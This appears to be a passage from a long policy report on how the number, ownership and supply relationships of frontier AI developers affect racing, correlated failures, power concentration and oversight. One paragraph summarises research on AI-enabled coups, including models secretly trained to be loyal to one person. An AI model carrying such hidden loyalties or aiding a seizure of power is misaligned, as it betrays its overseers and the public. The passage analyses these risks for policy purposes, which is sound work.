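These percentages are illustrations, and they depend heavily on Gan's starting figure of 75 percent. If Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the common limit lowers the risk to 4 percent. The comparison between measures is more useful than the percentages themselves. Removing one of three labs helps, but a common limit on everyone's speed helps more, which supports trying a conduct rule first against racing. However, a mild limit helps only slightly more than removing a lab. The limit that lowers the risk to 6 percent is close to a ban, because it leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research.

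Safety rules that do not address speed reduce risk less. In Gan's model, labs that must raise the share of computing power they use for safety research from 5 to 25 percent respond by racing harder. The risk falls only to 54 percent, about the same as if one lab were removed.

Gan's main calculation holds the industry's total danger constant for a given level of research, so the risk rises only because of how the labs behave. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose with each additional lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

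The number of developers would matter much less if no lab could get ahead of the others. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly. In practice, labs publish late or keep findings secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

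More resources always bring powerful AI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. In a market with few firms, more resources can make AI safer, because a richer firm can invest in both speed and safety. Cutting every firm's access to computing power could therefore make AI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also supports a publicly funded project that puts safety first, because it could reduce the risk by making private firms more cautious. This means the effect of adding a developer depends partly on who that developer is.

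Two firms don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle, and it grows with the gap. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is more likely when safety research is faster and when firms are more patient.

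This model partly reverses the earlier result about information. When teams choose their level of safety only once, a leader that knows its rivals are close has a reason to choose a lower one. When firms can respond to each other, each can speed up if it sees its rival doing so, and that threat discourages both from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before anyone notices. Since frontier developers make decisions continually, the later result seems the better guide to policy, although it covers only two firms.

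Competition can also cause firms to release AI too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it further. Releasing early earns a larger market share, but it also shows the other firm whether a similar product is safe, so each may prefer to let its rival take the risk. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, and finally to waiting, which is also what would maximise their joint profit.

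There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. If companies behave similarly, the distance between developers may matter as much as their number. But the experiment kept the competitive structure constant, so it can't show whether six developers would be more reckless than three.

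### Adding up the chances

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's disaster. If any developer can cause one, extra developers add risk even when their behaviour doesn't change.

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster among *n* developers is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

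| Developers | Chance for each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1% | 2.97% |
| Six | 1% | 5.85% |
| Six, racing harder | 1.5% | 8.67% |
| Six, taking more care | About 0.5% | 2.97% |

A breakup that turned three developers into six would therefore have to halve the danger from each just to keep the total risk to the public from rising. Competition for safety-minded customers or staff would have to be very effective to do that.

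The calculation assumes that each company adds a fixed amount of danger. If the danger comes instead from each large training run, and the six companies together do as many runs as the three did, the breakup adds no danger unless it makes them more careless. Likewise, a merger does little to reduce danger if the combined company continues both research programmes. In some cases it could increase the danger, for instance by putting both sets of model weights behind one badly defended network. A regulator should therefore ask how a breakup or merger would change the number of dangerous activities as well as the number of companies.

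### When many users depend on few models

Different developers' models are unlikely to fail independently. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods, and train on much of the same text. If three models had exactly the same flaws, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 percent instead of 2.97 percent, because all three would fail together or not at all. But the chance that all three fail would rise from one in a million to one in a hundred.

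Which of these matters more depends on the harm. If a single escaped model can do irreparable damage, the chance that at least one model fails matters most. If the harm comes from losing a service, a society can usually cope with the failure of one model as long as others keep working.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each bank in a country relies on an AI model from only one supplier. The banks are split equally among the models, and each model has an independent 1 percent chance of a disabling flaw.

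| Models in use | Chance that some banks fail | Chance that at least half of them fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| Three | 2.97% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| Six | 5.85% | About 1 in 51,000 |

With more models, failures are more frequent, but far fewer of them are national. The same share of banks fails on average however many models there are. Having more developers helps by spreading the failures out, which matters a lot when banks lend to each other or a hospital needs somewhere to send its patients.

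In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals at the same time. Choi and colleagues warn that a bug in one of a few widely used AI systems could cause similar disruption in finance or health care. An attacker could also look for such a bug to exploit.

Separate companies provide this protection only if their models fail differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, in one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. The result suggests that six developers would provide less protection than the table implies,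 although wrong answers on a test are not the same as disabling flaws. A breakup would provide the least protection at first, because both new companies would begin with copies of the same model.

Similarity between products can also encourage racing. In Choi and colleagues' model, a head start is most valuable when both products turn out to be safe, because the early firm then keeps customers it would otherwise have shared. Similar products are more likely to both be safe, so each firm has more to gain by releasing first.

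A conduct rule can reduce the danger to users without changing the number of developers. A bank regulator could require each bank to keep a second supplier ready, or limit how much of the banking system may run on one model. Either rule helps only if a second supplier has a sufficiently different model, so both require a minimum number of developers.

### One central project

If fewer developers are safer, the most extreme policy is to allow only one. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only organisation in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on developing it anywhere else. Others have suggested a national version, in which the American government would combine the leading companies' efforts, perhaps with allied countries as partners.

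The members of a joint laboratory would have no domestic rival to beat, so they could wait for safety research without falling behind. They could pool scarce researchers and processors, protect one set of model weights, and share what they learned about failures. A government would also have only one organisation to inspect.

The plan would still depend on a conduct rule, the ban on outside development. Merging Alder, Birch and Cedar removes three competitors, but a former employee with enough money could start a fourth. The ban would need continuous enforcement, and an outsider could gain more by breaking it if the joint project did well.

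Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the national version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought it would reduce racing among Western companies but could either ease or intensify the race with China. Combining American resources might give the project a large enough lead to slow down. But China might see the project as a threat and speed up its own work.

Hadshar and Davidson were similarly uncertain about security. A central project could get more help from intelligence agencies, and thieves would have fewer places to attack. But the project would also be a more valuable target, and the government could help several companies protect themselves without merging them. Overall, the two guessed, with great uncertainty, that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They preferred to work on safeguards that would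 help whether there was one project or several.

Felstead favours a less drastic way to get some of the benefits. Labs could do safety research together to reduce the hostility between them, while still competing with different products and services. In the race model, this lowers hostility (*e*) without changing the number of developers (*n*).

The danger of concentrated power is partly economic. A sole developer could charge what it liked for a tool that most businesses needed, or refuse to supply a competitor. The political danger may be greater. Leaders trying to seize power illegally have normally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and many have failed because enough of those people refused. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

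*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a developer could secretly train its models to serve a particular person, even after the government or army has adopted them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

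The number of developers matters most for exclusive access. If Birch's models are nearly as good as Alder's, a parliament, a court or a rival agency can use them to check what Alder's models are doing. This protection disappears if Alder gets far ahead, and does little good if both developers work only for the same president.

The effect on secret loyalties is more mixed. With six developers, more people are in a position to plant one. But if the army buys from several of them, a single compromised model controls less, and a competing developer's model can help examine it.

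Conduct rules could reduce all three dangers. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, keep records that no executive can delete, and let outsiders search for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy from several suppliers. But if there were only one project, the people running it might also have influence over whoever enforces these rules. A second developer provides some protection even when enforcement fails, which is a good reason to keep at least two.

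Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' public project would avoid part of this problem because it would operate alongside private companies. But it would have to stay cautious when it fell behind them, which a government that had spent tens of billions of dollars on a laboratory might find hard to accept.

### How concentrated the frontier is

Counts of developers vary by source. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Active text models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. The OECD still described the market as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counted about four firms at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. David Sacks counted only Anthropic and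 OpenAI in his post telling them to slow down.

Competition authorities usually look at market shares as well as the number of firms. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market that scores more than 1,800 is highly concentrated. If four of 47 developers each had 22.5 percent of the market and the other 43 divided the remaining 10 percent equally, the index would be about 2,030, roughly the same as for five equal firms.

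Even a good index of sales would help answer only some of the safety questions. Racing depends on how many developers are close enough to take the lead. The risk of correlated failure depends on how many hospitals and banks use each model, and even an unpopular model can matter if they all use it for the same task. Exclusive access depends on the gap between the best model and the next best, including unreleased models.

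Economists disagree about whether the frontier will become more concentrated. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. Training a frontier model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as a company gains users. A company that makes several models can also share staff and data among them. Newcomers have trouble getting enough processors, data and skilled people. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among models behind the frontier.

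They saw the same conflict over safety that appears in the race models. A dominant developer would have less reason to rush and more reason to prevent accidents, but an economy that relied on its models would be vulnerable to their flaws. They recommended keeping the market open to new competitors while regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, quality and access.

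Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive but compare the cost with the size of the market. If GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train, as some people speculated, that was small compared with the more than $13 billion in revenue OpenAI expected in 2025. Later developers can also catch up for less money. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending just over $5 million to train a better model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure excludes earlier research but point out that others can now build on that research.

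They also doubt that popular products will become unbeatable by collecting more user data. Developers increasingly improve models by having them practise on problems with answers that a computer can check, which depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users. Customers also have different preferences. One customer might pay for both Claude and ChatGPT, using Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics.

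Since Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023, the market has not become a monopoly, and prices have fallen. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view, though a few years are not long enough to settle the question. The main uncertainty is whether a lead in AI will become self-reinforcing. Choi and colleagues note that a lab with better internal models can use them to develop the next generation faster. If this effect becomes strong enough, followers could fall further behind even as copying older models gets cheaper.

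Goldstein and Salib think that today's market concentration may be close to ideal for innovation, because a temporary lead rewards a company for advancing the frontier and quick followers force it to advance again. In the race models, the same fast progress is a source of danger. People who agree on the facts about this market can therefore still disagree about whether it needs more competitors.

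The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues for more competition and warns that the public loses whether consolidation or regulation protects the established firms. It thinks a competitive market could produce well-behaved AI if customers know enough about each product's risks, and that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 help inform them. Informed customers will probably avoid a model that deletes their files, but they have less reason to avoid one that mainly endangers other people.

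### Licences and compute caps

A government could also set the number of developers directly or affect it by limiting computing power. The details of a licence or cap determine whether it is a structural measure.

| Measure | Effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|
| Licence open to all who qualify | Sets no limit, though high costs may keep some out |
| Fixed number of licences | Sets a maximum |
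| Cap on each training run | Sets no limit and may let more developers reach the frontier |
| Cap on each developer's total computing power | Limits size and makes a single dominant developer harder to create |

An open licence, available to any developer that meets its conditions, is a conduct rule checked before entry. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed such a system, in which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. The body could refuse careless applicants without limiting the number of careful ones. However, if qualifying took three years and $200 million, the law could reduce the number of developers almost as effectively as an explicit limit.

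If the number of licences is fixed, even a very careful newcomer has to wait for one to become available. This scarcity makes the licences valuable. New York City has limited its yellow taxis this way since 1937, and by 2014 a taxi permit sold for about $1 million. Holders of AI licences would have much more money at stake and would lobby hard against issuing another. But the threat of losing such a valuable licence could make them obey safety rules when a small fine would not.

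Limiting the number of developers doesn't stop the licensed companies from racing each other. Issuing three licences would remove the fear that a fourth company might enter, but would otherwise leave Alder, Birch and Cedar with the same incentives they have now. In Gan's illustration, allowing only two companies lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent, while a mild common limit on speed lowers it to 47 percent without forcing any company out.

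Fast followers are another problem. If Goldstein and Salib are right that others can match a frontier model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, then a law that covers only the most expensive projects will delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months. To delay it longer, the law would have to cover cheaper projects too, and other countries would have to cooperate.

A cap on each training run stops Alder from getting ahead just by spending ten times as much as Birch, so the two may have less reason to race on scale. But if the largest permitted run cost $500 million, any smaller company that could raise the money could match Alder's computing power. This might bring in more competitors and move the race to better algorithms, which a regulator would find harder to see.

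The cap would also allow more capable models over time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the cap could, after two years, produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady, and the companies would object each time.

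A cap on the total computing power that one developer may hold comes closer to a structural measure. If no developer could have more than a quarter of the country's AI processors, it would take at least four developers to use them all, and two developers with 15 percent each could not merge without giving some up. A company already above the limit would have to sell processors or cancel contracts, which resembles a divestiture. Someone would still have to track the processors, including those a developer rents abroad.

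This kind of cap would protect against concentrated control, but it might keep more developers in the race. It could also reduce safety by leaving each firm with fewer resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this can raise the risk when there are only a few firms. A regulator could lessen that effect by exempting processors used for safety research, but it would then have to decide which research counts.

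Any limit on the number or size of developers also needs a definition of a separate developer. Counting companies under common control as one, as banking law does, would stop Alder from evading a size limit by splitting its processors between two subsidiaries. A cloud company that owned 30 percent of both Alder and Birch would be a harder case, because the two might look legally independent even though they shared an owner that profited from both.

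## Ownership and vertical integration

Amazon owns shares in two competing developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rents processors to both, and trains its own models. A stake in a competitor, customer or supplier is called a cross-holding. Cross-holdings connect the leading developers to a few suppliers without merging them, and none of the testing laws restricts these stakes.

### Who owns and supplies the developers

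Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Amazon now owns 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon has also lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 percent, but Amazon chose to keep a cap on its ownership.

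OpenAI's ownership is more spread out. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent in October 2025, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, though OpenAI's later sales of new shares will have reduced that percentage. The Japanese investment company SoftBank has about 13 percent, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times, puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5 percent. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026).

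The same companies have signed very large supply contracts with the developers. The totals below cover several years and come from HotHardware, The Decoder and a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, less now; $250 billion of cloud services | Bought shares in November 2026; $31 billion of cloud services | MAI |
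| Amazon | About 5%; $138 billion of cloud services | 14.7%; $110 billion of cloud services | Nova |
| Alphabet (Google) | Sells it cloud services | 13.7%; $111 billion of cloud services | Gemini |
| Nvidia | $30 billion investment; chips | Bought shares in November 2026; chips | Nemotron |

Google DeepMind and xAI need no such partners. They belong to Alphabet and SpaceX, which have data centres of their own.

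Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Those sales made up 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. They are Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales agents, competitors and customers.

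Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls these stakes hedges, because if Google's own models fall behind Anthropic's, Google still earns something from Anthropic's success. He suspects that the investors avoid controlling stakes only because they would alarm regulators. Minority stakes do tend to fall outside merger law. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company. The authority had earlier identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six technology companies, as Kirkwood (2025) recounts in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*.

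Some suppliers and developers also buy whole companies. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main place where developers share open models, and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has asked whether owning Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Nvidia's chief executive has promised to keep the site open to rival chips and clouds, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. If the department accepted that promise as a condition of the deal, it would be a conduct remedy and, as usual with such remedies, someone would have to keep checking that Nvidia complied.

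The department's questions are part of a longer investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, and they may lead to nothing, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Investigators have also looked at a 2025 deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers. Such a deal can give a buyer much of what it wants from a company without an acquisition.

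When SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, an application came under the ownership of a frontier developer. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI (2026) said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. As an independent company, Cursor could offer its customers models from several competing developers, but the acquisition made it part of a competitor that OpenAI did not want to supply.

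### What the FTC staff found

FTC staff examined three of these relationships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025): Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The commission had ordered all five companies to provide information, so the staff could read contracts that outsiders had not seen.

Besides shares, some cloud companies received rights to a portion of the developer's revenue, and some received rights to be consulted about certain decisions or to limit them. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, so part of the investment returned to the investor as sales. Some terms also gave a cloud company exclusivity, for example by restricting which other clouds could host or sell the developer's models.

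The partners also shared information, and cloud companies could learn about a developer's technology, finances and performance in ways competitors could not. The staff thought the partnerships might make it harder for other developers to obtain processors and engineers, and expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to change suppliers.

This is good evidence of what the contracts allowed in 2024, but the staff were studying competition and did not investigate whether a partner had used its rights to hurry or delay a release. Some of the terms have since changed. OpenAI and Microsoft ended their exclusive arrangement in April 2026, so OpenAI can now sell its products on any cloud, according to HotHardware. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032, but other companies may now obtain one too.

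Anthropic warns in its prospectus (the document a company gives investors before selling shares) that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how much computing power they allocate to it. It also acknowledges that relying on so few partners could cause "conflicts of interest", Business Standard reports.

### Pressure from investors

An investor that wants a developer to move faster needs a way to compel it. The investor might vote for new directors, withhold money or, if it also supplies the developer's processors, withhold those.

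Voting rights give outside investors little control over Anthropic, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, the founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares give it no claim on profits, elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less for that reason. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the law allows the directors to be cautious but does not force them to be. thezvi doubts that the trust is much of a safeguard. He thinks it looks more like a competent governance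 body than a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI seemed to give Amazon stronger leverage, but the reported terms are poor evidence that it made OpenAI hurry. Amazon promised $50 billion in February 2026, of which $35 billion reportedly depended on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence. Either condition would have given OpenAI a reason to move faster. Yet Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI was still a private company. The two companies may have relaxed the terms, or the early report may have been wrong.

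The supply contracts may matter more than the shares. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that fell due within a year of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs its sales to keep growing. It must pay for much of the capacity "regardless of actual usage", so idle processors would still cost money during a pause. Anthropic could use some of them to serve existing customers or do safety research, but that might not bring in enough new revenue.

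This pressure is not yet acute. Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised roughly $105 billion more in November. It could meet next year's commitments even if its revenue stopped growing for a while. The contracts also protect suppliers, since a cloud company that Anthropic has to pay anyway loses little rent if training stops for three months.

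Investor demand for speed doesn't fully explain recent decisions by executives. OpenAI held back a new model in September after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and Sam Altman signalled that the company would delay going public because of the growing risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* argues that Anthropic's successful offering then increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly. A company can go public quickly without releasing models quickly, although it usually wants impressive products to show investors.

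Pressure from owners is also hard to separate from pressure from rivals. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI. A founder who owned every share might believe the same. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while conceding that capability might outpace safety. The filings are good evidence that developers need a great deal of revenue, but there is no comparable public evidence that a particular shareholder made a developer cut its safety work.

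### Owners with shares in rival developers

An investor that owns parts of two developers might want them to race less. In the earlier example, if Alder released its model early while Birch waited, Alder gained $2 billion and Birch lost $6 billion. An investor with 10 percent of each would gain $200 million on Alder and lose $600 million on Birch, so it would prefer Alder to wait.

The shareholder prefers restraint by Alder only if its percentage stake in Alder is less than three times its stake in Birch. Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, a ratio of just under three. If the invented profits were accurate for these companies, Amazon would barely care whether Anthropic waited, but would strongly prefer that OpenAI wait.

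Renting out processors can reverse this preference. Suppose the shareholder with 10 percent of each company is also their cloud provider. If both companies release early, their combined profit falls by $6 billion, costing the shareholder $600 million. But if the race makes them rent enough extra computing power to earn the cloud business another $1 billion, the shareholder is better off with the race. Nvidia is in a similar position because faster training sells more chips.

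Economists disagree about whether shared owners soften ordinary competition. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that overlapping shareholders raised American airline fares by 3 to 7 percent. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the airline data and attributed the apparent effect to other causes. Neither study offers much evidence about safety, because AI developers compete partly to be first, while airlines compete on price for the same passengers every day.

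A shared owner also has few proper ways to restrain Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, and arranging for both developers to slow down might create the sort of agreement that antitrust law forbids. Amazon can more easily learn about both companies. An owner that let each developer know how close the other was could make the race worse, intentionally or not. This is still conjecture, because Amazon acquired its stake in OpenAI only in 2026 and no public record shows that it has influenced either company's pace.

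### Cloud companies as monitors

A large training run needs thousands of processors to work together for weeks. The company that owns them knows who is renting them and how heavily they are running, even if it can't see the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large AI customers, verify what they are doing, and cut off those that break the rules. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) suggests that if cloud companies were liable for harm that their customers cause with AI, they would have to develop ways of screening those customers.

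Suppose a law required cloud companies to report training runs that lack proper safeguards, and Amazon noticed one at Anthropic. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. If the report made the shares fall by 10 percent from $83, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on paper. If Anthropic was paying Amazon $1 billion for the run and 30 percent of that was profit, cancelling the run would cost Amazon only $300 million, or nothing if Anthropic had to pay anyway.

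A cloud company may also have a reason to be too strict. Google's own models compete with Anthropic's, so Google might gain if a false alarm stopped Anthropic's training for a month. Its shares in Anthropic give it the opposite incentive, and a regulator would struggle to tell which interest had shaped a given report. Illinois already forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developers they inspect. The same reasoning would bar Amazon and Google from monitoring Anthropic.

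When a developer owns its data centres, there is no independent cloud company to monitor it. Google would have to report on Google DeepMind, and SpaceX on xAI. Separating the cloud business from the developer would create an outside monitor, which is probably the clearest safety benefit of this kind of structural remedy.

A conduct rule could achieve some of what separation would by requiring cloud companies to send usage records automatically to a regulator whenever a training run passed a certain size. This would leave the companies little chance to decide what to report, though the regulator would still have to make sure that the records were complete. An independent cloud company would also be an imperfect monitor, because it would want to keep a customer that spends $100 billion.

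The proposal is technically sound because cloud companies already have to measure usage to bill customers. Their contracts and shareholdings show a clear conflict of interest. The claim that a cloud company would hide a dangerous run is an inference from its incentives, and nobody has documented a case.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring is a hard case for the distinction between conduct and structural remedies, because regulators allowed a change of ownership in return for promises about conduct. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business since the business began in 2019. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent. That stake was worth $130 billion at the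 time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the plan. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' profits.
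- A safety committee of the Foundation can order safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chairman sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The working test classifies the parts of this settlement differently. The Foundation's power over the board is structural, since it determines who controls the company. The duty to ignore profits when deciding about safety governs conduct and is very difficult to supervise. A director who approves a risky release can always say that the mission required it, for example because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. The committee's power to stop a release falls between the two, because it puts the decision in a separate body but depends on that body's willingness to use it.

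The committee's independence is uncertain. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The Foundation's wealth is also largely in OpenAI shares, so a decision that lowers the company's value leaves the Foundation less money for charitable work. Before 2025 the nonprofit also had a claim on the largest profits, but the restructuring removed the limit on other investors' profits, which had reduced their reward for taking risks.

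OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a model shows that the company can still withhold a release under its new ownership. The decision is weaker evidence that the conditions work, because the public doesn't know whether the committee forced it or the executives would have made it anyway.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked a court for a structural remedy. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he had given money to. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought Altman's removal from the company's leadership, a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and $150 billion in damages. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) gives the figure as $134 billion.

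On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The deadline was three years for his claim about the charity and two for his claim of unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed those claims, including the related claim against Microsoft. Musk said he would appeal. According to SFist, a separate question, whether OpenAI and Microsoft had violated antitrust law when they raised money, was still unresolved.

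The jury never considered whether the restructuring was lawful, so the case does not show when a court would undo one. Even a victory for Musk would have been an awkward safety measure, because the court would have undone the restructuring to enforce a promise to a charity, whatever the effect on risk. A reversal might have restored the limit on investors' profits, but OpenAI would still have had the same models, the same rivals and enormous bills.

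### Proposals to separate the layers

Narechania and Sitaraman make the most detailed legal case for structural separation in AI. They find that a few large firms dominate chips and cloud computing, the lower layers of the supply chain. Their main proposal is to bar cloud companies from owning businesses in the layers above. A cloud company would resemble an electricity supplier, which sells the same product to everyone and has no other business of its own to favour.

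Narechania and Sitaraman model their proposed ban on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which prohibited railroads from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. A railroad that owned coal mines could otherwise charge competing mines more or send them fewer wagons. They think a ban is easier to administer than a rule of equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. They also discuss the milder alternative, in which a cloud company could keep its models but would have to serve rival developers on equal terms, perhaps at regulated prices.

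The reach of the railroad law depended heavily on the definition of ownership. In 1909, in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.*, the Supreme Court held that a railroad could carry the goods of a coal company in which it owned shares. Railroads could therefore keep much of what the act had apparently required them to give up. An AI law with the same gap would require Google to spin off Google DeepMind but let it keep its 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic.

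Two advocacy groups have proposed or discussed similar separations. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023), from the AI Now Institute, considers splits at several points, including between chips and cloud computing. *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), from the Open Markets Institute, focuses mainly on the power of large platforms over everyone who depends on them. It proposes treating cloud computing as essential infrastructure and separating it from the platforms' other businesses.

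| Split | Who supports or discusses it | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud from models and applications | Narechania and Sitaraman, AI Now | Cloud companies that favour their own AI products |
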